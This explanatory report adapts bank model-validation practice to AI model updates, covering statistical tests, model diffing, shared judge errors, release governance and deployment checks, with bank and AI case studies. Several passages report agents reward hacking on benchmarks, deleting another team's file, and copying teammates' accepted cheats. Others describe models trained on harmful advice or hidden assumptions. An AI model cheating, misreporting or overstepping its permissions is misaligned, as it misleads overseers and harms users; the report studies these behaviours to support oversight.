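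½ × (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.15

so at least 15% of the answers would have to change to turn one pattern into the other. The measure does not show whether the change is for the better. For that, Garcia-Lorite and Merino's framework can weight each response by the harm it would do, whereas McNemar's test treats 30 clumsy refusals and 30 dangerous answers alike.

Repeated runs are most useful for a few important prompts. To estimate an average failure rate, a validator usually learns more by spending the same money on new prompts. Even 100 runs of one prompt have about a 90% chance of missing a response that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

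The test prompts have to stay the same from one version to the next. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing successive versions of text classifiers, stores its test set with a hash so that any change to the set can be detected. In a small pilot, it flagged regressions after the kinds of updates that often improve accuracy or efficiency. Storing the classifier's numbers at lower precision caused only one regression. A frontier developer should also add some fresh prompts each time, because its teams may gradually tune the model to the fixed set.

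### Testing 200 behaviours at once

A frontier validator would want to compare far more than one behaviour. Suppose the validator tests 200, from refusing medical questions to deleting files without permission, and flags every p-value below 0.05. If the update has changed nothing, about ten behaviours will still be flagged. Thirteen such updates a year would produce about 130 false alarms, and people would probably stop taking the alarms seriously. The p-value of 0.025 in the example above would also be unremarkable, since chance alone would produce about five results at least as extreme in each update.

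The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of tests. With 200 tests, the limit becomes 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but makes real changes easier to miss. The 45 prompts in the example would have to split 35 to 10 before the validator could flag the behaviour.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The validator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank k a limit of k × 0.00025. They find the last p-value that is within its limit, then flag it and everything above it. With invented results:

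| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| 2 | 0.00010 | 0.00025 | 0.00050 |
| 3 | 0.00040 | 0.00025 | 0.00075 |
| 4 | 0.00090 | 0.00025 | 0.00100 |
| 5 | 0.00120 | 0.00025 | 0.00125 |
| 6 | 0.00600 | 0.00025 | 0.00150 |

If none of the later p-values is within its limit, Benjamini–Hochberg flags five behaviours and Bonferroni flags two. Under the usual assumptions, an average of no more than 5% of the behaviours that Benjamini–Hochberg flags will be false alarms. Benjamini–Hochberg seems the better choice for most behaviours, because a validator can tolerate an occasional wasted investigation.

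For the most serious behaviours, even this is too lenient towards the update. If the new version seems more willing to help with a pathogen, the validator should follow up any p-value below 0.05 with a second test on new prompts. Only about one false alarm in twenty would recur in the second test. The developer should also fix the list of behaviours before testing. Otherwise, it could add 1,800 trivial ones, which would make the Bonferroni limit ten times stricter and hide a real problem.

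### Differences that nobody thought to test for

Even a long list contains only behaviours that someone thought of. Researchers can use methods called model diffing to look for differences between models without a list.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user requests to two models. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, a program grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summed up each group in a sentence, such as "model A uses more tables". The researchers then checked these sentences on 500 other requests, which is essential because a search through thousands of possible differences will always find some that are due to chance.

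They tried the method on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes Google had not documented. The stable version was more conversational, while the preview used more structured formatting. A direct count confirmed the difference in formatting, with tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. This change is harmless to most people, but it could break a customer's software that expects plain text.

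A more worrying test used a small model that the researchers had trained on risky financial advice. The method found that this model gave harmful advice. That description applied to only 3.4% of the answer pairs, but it correctly identified the trained model every time. The trained model's answers were also much shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496. A validator who ranked the findings by how often they applied could easily have put the harmful advice near the bottom.

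The method failed on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model never stated this assumption in its answers to the 1,000 requests. Their alternative method missed it too. It passes the answers through another model and looks for differences in that model's internal activity, so it also depends on what the answers contain. Rare behaviours are likely to be missed for a similar reason, because the sampled answers may not include them. If a behaviour occurs in one answer in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing it.

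A validator should also worry about a method that reports differences where there are none. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and Balaji, 2026) presents a pipeline that compares free-form answers and tests each suspected difference statistically. In the paper's experiments, the pipeline reliably recovered planted changes and did not report differences when there were none. It also found unexpected side effects of real interventions, such as removing knowledge from a model.

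A developer with the weights can also compare the two models' internals. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a network trained on the internal activity of two models to separate features they share from features only one has. The paper extends the technique to models with different architectures, which would help when an update uses a new base model. Such a comparison might in principle reveal an assumption that never appears in the model's outputs.

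A more unusual approach is to have the model report its own changes. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains models to explain their behaviour and finds that the explanations can continue to match that behaviour as further training changes it, without new labelled examples. Such reports could be a low-effort early warning, but the developer would still have to check them against what the model does.

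These methods are useful for deciding what to test next, but none of them can show that an update has no other side effects. Kempf and colleagues do not consider the methods they studied ready to be used alone as safety audits.

### Errors that models share

The new version and a challenger can agree and both be wrong. Treating their agreement as proof that they are right gives the "false degree of comfort" that the 2011 guidance warns against. Two credit scores built on data from the same boom years will agree and will fail in the same recession. UBS took similar comfort from AAA ratings that were based on the same rising house prices as its own view.

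Language models are alike in much the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would produce 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

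Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for a frontier developer, because the rival models good enough to serve as challengers are also the most likely to share its model's errors.

More recent results suggest that adding models does not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

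### When one model grades another

Shared errors matter most when a language model does the grading. Developers have a strong reason to use one because human grading is slow. If a person needs three minutes to compare two answers, comparing the answers to 5,000 prompts for each of 200 behaviours would take 50,000 hours.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of such judges adds. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth depends on φ, the average correlation between judges' errors:

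effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 (1 / 0.391). When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong.

On the main dataset, the panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On the other two, the best judge beat the panel. This comparison is slightly unfair to panels, since a developer may not know beforehand which judge is best. People also often disagree about the sentences in these datasets, so the judges may have less trouble with clearer questions. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes when the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers, which is close to what a validator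 would ask them to do.

A judge that shares a model's errors can even reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose the old version answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge marks an answer as right only if it matches the judge's own. The judge's answers match 85 of those 90. The judge also makes the same mistake as the old version on 3 of the other 10 questions, so it marks 88 answers as right. The developer then fixes only those 3 mistakes. The new version is right on 93 questions, but the judge marks the 3 corrected answers as wrong, so the score falls from 88 to 85.

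Kim and colleagues found this kind of distortion in real data. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A frontier developer that grades its new model with last year's model is therefore likely to underestimate the new model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues advise measuring the error for each pair of judge and model, using questions with known answers.

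A validator should use a program as the judge wherever possible. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) shows how to extend this to cheating, which usually takes a person or another model to recognise. The benchmark plants opportunities to cheat in ordinary computer tasks, in places where software can detect whether an agent has used them. It will not catch other ways of cheating, so it complements a human reader.

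For everything else, people should grade a random sample of the answers, including cases in which all the model judges agreed. Kohli's panel was wrong on about 9% of the items on which it was unanimous, and reviewing disagreements would not have revealed those errors. The developer should use the same judge for both versions and hide from it which version wrote each answer. If the developer replaces the judge and the model at the same time, it cannot tell which of them caused a change in the score.

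### An outside benchmark for cheating

Bank validators often prefer a benchmark from outside the bank, and some outside benchmarks are now available to frontier developers too. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It includes a test of reward hacking, which here means that an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

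The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

For a validator, the tracker has two advantages over a developer's own tests. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, so developers can't easily train on them, and it runs the same scenarios on every model. Gray Swan covers the cost of the public tests and has written rules on conflicts of interest. It needs such rules, because some AI developers are also customers for its private evaluations.

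Twenty-five scenarios are enough to show that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than Gemini 4 Neon in situations like these, but too few to rank models with similar scores. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Repeating each scenario reduces the uncertainty about that scenario, but not about situations outside the 25. Even if the 25 were a random sample of real tasks and a model cheated in none of them, it might still cheat in up to 11% of all kinds of task.

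The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, as does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The developer could probably fix or restrict the first model fairly easily, while the second might do harm in any product. A validator should therefore compare the old and new versions scenario by scenario.

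The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured cheating in tests of cybersecurity skills. In 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6-Sol in 12.6%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. If the runs were independent, chance could easily explain both the fall from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and the slight rise to GPT-5.6-Sol. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the rates as lower bounds, because a language model monitored the runs and may have missed some cases.

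A benchmark's result can depend heavily on the wording of its rules. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested OpenAI's Astra shortly before version 6.2 appeared on the tracker. The prompt told the model that its ability to play chess was being evaluated, and the model used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out such help, the model used the program in none of 5 games. Although the sample is small, the difference is too large to be chance. Whether the first 20 games count as cheating depends on what one thinks the original prompt allowed. A validator should therefore test an update with both vague and explicit rules, since real users often give vague ones.

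Whether an agent cheats can also depend on what its teammates do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of them still cheated. A low rate of cheating among agents tested alone is therefore poor evidence of how they will behave in a product where they work in teams. For such a product, the validator should test both versions in teams, and in some runs plant a teammate's cheat where the other agents can see it.

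## Deciding on release: independent validators and their power to stop it

Test results alone rarely settle whether to release a new version. Someone has to weigh a small rise in one kind of failure against a large fall in another, and decide what to do about doubts that no test has measured, such as OpenAI testers' unease about the GPT-4o update that flattered users. Banks try to involve people in such decisions who gain nothing from a model's approval.

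### What independence is for

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC called for independent validation because independence makes honest criticism more likely. Under their guidance, developers and users can do some of the validation themselves, provided that an independent person reviews the work critically and adds further checks. Separate reporting lines help, but a bank should judge independence by its validators' actions and their results.

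A validator can lack incentive, competence or influence. A bank can improve incentives by tying validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their reviews. Competent validation requires people who know the business as well as the mathematics. To have influence, validators need explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and a superior with enough standing to get problems fixed.

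The guidance suggests looking for evidence of validators' influence in a record of models that the bank changed because of validation. An AI developer could easily keep a list of the updates that its validators altered, delayed or stopped. If one update in five had a fault worth fixing, the chance of thirteen in a row without one would be only about 5%. A year of approvals every four weeks with no changes would therefore suggest that the validators were missing faults or being ignored. Validators could pad the list with trivial demands, so someone should read the changes as well as count them.

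The people who use a model also criticise it, but the 2011 guidance warns that they are less likely to object to a result that gives them an advantage. A product manager whose launch depends on a safety score will look much harder for errors in a failing score than in a passing one.

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve now holds that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, "rather than on organizational structure". It still asks for enough independence to keep reviewers objective, and mentions conflicts of interest between development and validation groups. A summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, describes the new guidance as more explicitly based on risk and each institution's circumstances.

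There is a good case for the change. A separate department can approve models without examining them properly, and a small firm may have only two or three people who understand a model at all. At an AI developer, the people best able to find a fault in a new training method may well be those who invented it.

Rigour is hard to see from outside. A supervisor or board member can check an organisation chart in minutes, but may learn that a review was careless only after a loss. Reviewers also tend to be less rigorous under pressure, which is greatest when their manager is responsible for the launch date. The case for keeping some formal separation seems stronger for frontier developers, since they have large commercial reasons to release quickly. Validators can still work closely with developers and use their tools, as long as they choose some of the tests, see the raw results and report to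 someone who is not responsible for the launch.

### Approval, conditions and exceptions

Validators need more options than yes and no. The bank guidance supports four decisions, which would work for an AI update as follows.

| Decision | When it is suitable | Example for an AI update |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The update meets every criterion | Full release |
| Approve with conditions | Validators know of a weakness that limits can contain | Release with the email tool switched off |
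| Allow use before validation is complete | The need is urgent and a test is unfinished | Release a security fix to all users, with extra monitoring and a deadline for the test |
| Reject | The fault is too severe to fix within the design | Return to the previous version and retrain |

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that finds significant deficiencies in a model should not use it or should use it only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies are resolved. SR 26-2 gives "an urgent business need" as one example of why a bank might use a model before validation is complete. A bank that does so should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected, and consider controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

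A developer should say beforehand which needs count as urgent, because the word could cover almost anything. A fix for a newly discovered way around a safeguard clearly qualifies. A rival's imminent launch may be urgent for the sales team, but waiting a week for the validators would not put any user at greater risk.

Compensating controls also need their own evidence, so the validator should test any filter on the new version's own failures. Suppose a new version gives dangerous help in 40 of every million conversations, and a filter catches 95% of such answers in its standard test. The developer would expect two to reach users. But if the new version phrases its answers differently from those in the test, the filter might catch only half, and 20 would reach users.

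Under the 2011 guidance, risk-control staff may grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation. Their authority is subject to controls, such as a timeline for finishing validation and limits on the model's use. The model inventory should list any exceptions to policy. The business unit that owns the model can ask for an exception but should not grant it.

Frequent updates create a loophole in this arrangement. Suppose a developer releases a version on 1 March with a long test of its agents unfinished, and has 30 days to complete the test. On 29 March the developer replaces that version with a new one and gets another 30 days. The developer could repeat this all year without ever finishing the test or missing a deadline. To prevent this, the deadline should be tied to the unfinished test and carry over to every later version.

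### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the bank's surplus deposits. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Rivals nicknamed one of the traders the London Whale because his positions were so large. The face value of the portfolio's net positions grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

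The two main accounts of what happened are a January 2013 report by a task force of the bank's managers and *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published that March.

The bank wanted a new VaR model for the portfolio because international capital rules were changing and the traders thought the existing model overstated their risk. The need became urgent in January 2012, when the CIO exceeded its own VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. An internal email had predicted that the new model would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%, so before anyone had approved the model, senior people expected it to end the breach.

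The London mathematician who built the model had never developed a VaR model before. According to the task force, he had asked for more support and not received enough. He submitted his method in late November 2011 to the Model Review Group, a separate team that validated the bank's models.

The group asked for only limited back-testing and did not analyse the results well enough. It also did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, because it reasoned that the new model was more sophisticated and should therefore be more accurate. The Federal Reserve and OCC had recommended this comparison in guidance issued less than a year earlier.

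The reviewers did notice that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets and that staff copied data between them by hand, which they knew could cause errors. They approved the model anyway on 30 January 2012, with an action plan that included automating the process, but the CIO did not complete the plan. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had rushed under pressure from the CIO, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the operational flaws.

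When the new model took effect, the CIO's reported VaR fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, well within its limit. Part of the fall came from a mistake. As Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported, a formula in one of the spreadsheets contained an error that lowered the VaR. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. With invented figures, if a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%,

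correct: 0.2 / 2.1 = 9.5%

as calculated: 0.2 / 4.2 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the spreadsheet halved every movement it measured this way. The error may not explain the whole fall in VaR, because the new model also differed in design. A validator who recalculated a single day by hand would probably have found the error.

The bank had other warnings besides VaR. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and advisory levels in the first four months of 2012. Using another risk measure, which it was introducing for the new capital rules, the bank estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. The CIO's chief market risk officer dismissed the figures as "garbage", but they turned out to be very close to the actual loss.

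The bank returned to the old model in May and restated the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. In September 2013 it agreed to pay US and UK regulators about $920 million in penalties.

### What failed at JPMorgan

The Model Review Group was not part of the CIO, but its review was still flawed. Several faults would have remained however the bank had arranged its reporting lines.

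| Weakness | Evidence | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives and independence | The people who wanted a lower VaR commissioned the model and pressed for its approval | Keep those over a limit away from the timing of the review |
| Competence | A first-time developer, little back-testing, no comparison with the old model | Experienced staff and a required list of tests |
| Influence | An unfinished action plan with no consequence, and limits that the CIO could breach repeatedly | Power to withdraw approval and to force a reduction in positions |

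The case therefore supports the point in SR 26-2 that structure cannot guarantee a good review, though structure can still matter. In 2011 the CIO's risk committee met only three times, and the people who usually attended all came from the CIO, so outsiders had little chance to object.

Better validation might not have prevented the losses either. Executives had already raised one limit when the portfolio breached it, and the CIO exceeded many others without having to stop. But a proper review would have removed the most convenient way to carry on, which was reporting that the risk had halved.

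The report by the bank's own task force raises the problem of independence again. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, doubted that the task force had judged Dimon, the chief executive, impartially, because it described its views on him as "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". JPMorgan Chase pointed out in a filing to investors that many of the actions required by the Federal Reserve and OCC in January 2013 matched the recommendations of the task force and of a board committee. This overlap is reasonable support for the task force's remedies, but is little evidence of whether it was too kind to Dimon. There is less reason to doubt what the report says about the model, since the report is quite damaging to the bank and the Senate's account agrees with its main points.

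### Who decides at the AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each assign some people to question a release. Their published rules change often, and the table below describes them as of 2025.

| Developer | Who tests and advises | Who decides | Role of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal evaluation teams test; the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations | The chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses | Can reverse a decision; its safety committee can delay a release |
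| Anthropic | Internal research and safeguards teams test and report on capabilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy | Receives the decision and the evidence before the company proceeds |
| Google DeepMind | Developers test during training; a group outside the development team runs separate tests | Internal councils that review safety and responsibility | Framework names company councils, not individuals |

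Google DeepMind's separate tests, which it calls assurance evaluations, come closest to bank practice. The group that runs them withholds its test data from the developers and shares only general findings, so the developers cannot easily train the model to pass.

OpenAI's arrangement clearly names a decision-maker, but the Safety Advisory Group only advises. In a bank that follows the 2011 guidance, control staff have the authority to restrict a model's use themselves. The safety committee of OpenAI's board has comparable power, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist from outside the company, has led it since September 2024. However, the committee cannot examine every change to a prompt or filter, so the check on most updates depends on whether executives listen to the people who did the tests.

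Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a formal role in the release decision, beyond giving advice. In 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. He had the competence and influence to stop a release, but his independence is more doubtful because he shared responsibility for the research that produced the models.

Competition may also weaken these rules. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its scaling policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models.

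Without such exceptions, a careful company can sometimes lose customers to a careless one without making anybody safer, but every company can make this argument about its rivals. A bank validator would also recognise that an exception based on rivals' behaviour has no natural end date. At the least, the developer should have to renew it at fixed intervals and show each time that the rival's system is still available and still lacks the safeguard.

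### Releases that developers delayed or restricted

In July 2025, for the second time that summer, OpenAI postponed the release of its first open-weight language model in years. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. It had strong reason for caution, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity, had its Safety Advisory Group review the results, and released the model on 5 August.

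Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 resembled a bank's use of a model before validation is complete. The company had neither confirmed nor ruled out that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards that crossing the threshold would have required. This is a sensible compensating control because it protects against the worse result until the tests are clear.

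The same release shows how release criteria can change. Eight days before it, Anthropic amended its policy so that the stricter security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since few companies could stop a determined and skilled employee. But JPMorgan's managers could have defended their new VaR model in a similar way, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because it was unreasonable or because the company could not yet meet it.

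In April 2026 Anthropic put tighter restrictions on a model, Claude Mythos Preview, giving it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. They were to use it mainly to find and fix such weaknesses in important software. In bank terms, this was an approval for limited use.

These cases show that developers sometimes delay or restrict a valuable model. They are weaker evidence that validators have power, because company leaders announced each decision and may have wanted it themselves. The clearest evidence would be a release that leaders wanted but validators stopped, but companies have little reason to publicise such a case.

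OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases. In 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing containing GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. A board can only stop releases it knows about, so the serving system should block any combination of weights, prompt and tools that lacks a recorded approval.

### Staff and time

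Neither the 2011 guidance nor SR 26-2 says how many validators a bank needs or how long they should take. As one indication, JPMorgan's Model Review Group had the bank's VaR model for about nine weeks, and that was a hurried review of a single model with one purpose. EU rules give supervisors at least two months' notice of middle-sized changes to credit models. Frontier developers often release their next model sooner than that.

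| Developer | Release | Next release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | 93 |

The time available for testing is shorter than these gaps, since the developer must first finish training the new model. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's newer models had only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. One of GPT-4's testers said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is plausible for existing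 tests, but automation helps less when testers need time to think of new ones.

The total work may be manageable. If there are thirteen updates a year and each needs 20 person-weeks of validation, the total is 260 person-weeks, or about six full-time people. But finishing each validation within one week would take 20 people, even if they could divide the work perfectly. Between validations, they could write new tests and look for faults in the version already in use.

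A team with no spare time causes long delays. In the simplest model of a queue, where updates arrive at random and reviews vary in length,

average wait before a review starts = average review time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of time that the team is busy. If a review takes a week on average, a team that is busy half the time keeps an update waiting for one week. A team that is busy 90% of the time keeps it waiting for nine. Scheduled releases would shorten the wait, but product managers facing anything like nine weeks would soon start asking for exceptions. A validation team that looks slightly too large is probably about the right size.

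Banks have a similar problem, though it develops more slowly. McKinsey's *The evolution of model risk management* (2017) estimated that the number of models at large institutions was growing by 10–25% a year. At 20%, the number doubles in about four years, so a validation team that stays the same size would have half as much time for each model.

AI validators need computing power as well as people, and they have to compete for it with teams that build products. In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which studied how to control very capable AI, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received anything close to that, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The team did research and did not approve releases, but a validation team without a guaranteed allocation could also be left unable to run its tests,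 even if it were formally independent.

### What a release gate needs

The developer should set the criteria before anyone sees the results, including how to treat uncertain results. In the earlier example of 5,000 paired prompts, the measured rise in failures was below the limit of 0.5 percentage points, but the top of its interval was above it, so people could disagree about whether the update passed. The criteria should state which figure has to stay below the limit. For serious harms, it should be the top of the interval, so that an update cannot pass on the basis of a small, uninformative test.

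The developer has to be able to correct criteria that turn out to be wrong. A stricter criterion can apply at once, but a more lenient one should wait for the next update unless someone with no part in the launch agrees in writing that the old one was mistaken. Under this rule, JPMorgan could still have replaced its VaR model, but the replacement would have been kept separate from the bank's need to end the breach.

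Each validator should write down a recommendation before hearing the others' views. In a meeting, a tester who senses a slight problem may keep quiet after three colleagues have praised the model. The record should include any dissent in the validator's own words, and the decision-maker should answer it in writing. The developer should send unresolved dissent to a board committee, check later whether the dissenters were right, and give their doubts more weight if they often were.

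One named person should decide whether to release the update, because each member of a committee can assume that somebody else has looked at an awkward result. That person should not be the head of the product, who is likely to focus on costs to the company. Suppose waiting four days for another test would cost the company $20 million. There is a 3% chance that the update has a fault that would do $2 billion of harm, and the test has an even chance of finding it. Waiting prevents $30 million of expected harm, so it is worthwhile. But if users and other outsiders would bear 90% of the harm, waiting saves the company only $3 million, which gives it a financial reason to release at once. A chief executive has the same incentive, so the board committee should also be able to stop the release.

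Every condition on a release needs a deadline, an owner and a consequence for missing it. For example, an update might be released with permission to read email but not to send it. The developer may switch sending on once validators have run 2,000 varied simulated tasks without a single unauthorised message, which would put the failure rate on such tasks below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. If the validators have not finished by the deadline, sending stays off. Under JPMorgan's action plan, by contrast, the model stayed in use whether or not the CIO automated its spreadsheets.

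## Checking the deployed system and monitoring it in use

A validator approves a specific combination of weights, prompts, tools and code, but users may receive a different one. An engineer can load the wrong file, or a server can make calculation errors even with the correct file. Banks check for such faults through process verification.

Under the 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC, only approved people should be able to change a model's code, and the bank should log every change so that auditors can trace it. The bank should also check that the input data remain accurate, complete and suited to the model's purpose. Software companies already control code changes in much the same way, so that part of bank practice needs little adapting.

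### Proving that the approved system is running

When a server starts, it can hash the weights it has loaded and compare the result with the hash in the model inventory. It can do the same for the system prompt, filters, tool list and serving settings, and refuse requests if anything differs.

A matching hash shows that the server has the right file, but not that it calculates correctly. The developer should also send a fixed set of texts to every type of server and compare the token probabilities with those from a slow, careful reference calculation. If the reference gives "Paris" a probability of 92.0% as the next word, a server that gives 91.9% is probably rounding differently, while one that gives 71% has a fault. Comparing only the answers would usually miss the fault, because both answers would normally be "Paris".

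The developer can check inputs just as simply by comparing the number of tokens in the document or conversation the user sent with the number that reached the model. If the numbers differ without a known reason, part of the text has gone missing.

### Wells Fargo's mortgage modifications

Wells Fargo used a software tool to decide whether borrowers who were behind on their mortgages qualified for easier terms. The calculation included attorneys' fees for foreclosure, which the tool overstated for years. The bank disclosed the error in August 2018 and raised its figures three months later in its *Form 10-Q* (2018), a quarterly filing.

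| | August 2018 disclosure | November 2018 filing |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the errors | April 2010 to October 2015 | March 2010 to April 2018 |
| Customers wrongly denied or not offered help | More than 600 | About 870 |
| Of these, completed foreclosures | About 400 | About 545 |

A small error in a fee can change a decision about a home. In an invented example, a borrower qualifies if the new monthly payment is no more than $1,000. An erroneous $2,000 in fees, spread over 30 years at 5% interest, adds about $11 a month, so a borrower whose payment should have been $995 would be refused because it was calculated as $1,006.

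When Wells Fargo first disclosed the error, it had set aside $8 million for affected customers, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo sets aside $8M to cover loan-mod mistakes*. That was roughly $13,000 for each customer it then knew of. IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018) reported that the bank maintained there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures. Some borrowers might have lost their homes even with easier terms. But without the error, all of those in the bank's count would have qualified for help, and it seems likely that some would have kept up the lower payments.

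The filing does not explain why nobody noticed the error for so long. One likely reason is that it affected the result only for borrowers close to the limit, so the overall refusal rate would hardly have changed. A wrongly refused borrower also had no obvious way to find the mistake, because Wells Fargo never charged customers the overstated fees. The bank's billing records and its modification tool therefore held different figures for the same fee, and comparing them for a few dozen borrowers would probably have exposed the error.

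Wells Fargo corrected the original calculation in October 2015, but related errors in the maximum allowable fees continued until it introduced new controls in April 2018. When a developer finds a fault, it should look for similar ones in related parts of the system and work out which past decisions the fault affected.

### Faults in serving Claude in 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that occurred in August and early September 2025 in the systems that run its Claude models.

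| Cause | Began | Effect | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The routing system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers, mainly from Claude Sonnet 4 | New routing logic on 4 September |
| Wrong settings on servers that use Google's TPU chips | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and broken code | Rollback on 2 September |
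| New code for picking tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips | Late August | Likely tokens sometimes dropped out, mainly in Claude Haiku 3.5 | Rollback on 4 September |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made it much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Once the system had sent a user to the wrong type of server, it tended to send that user's later requests there too, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

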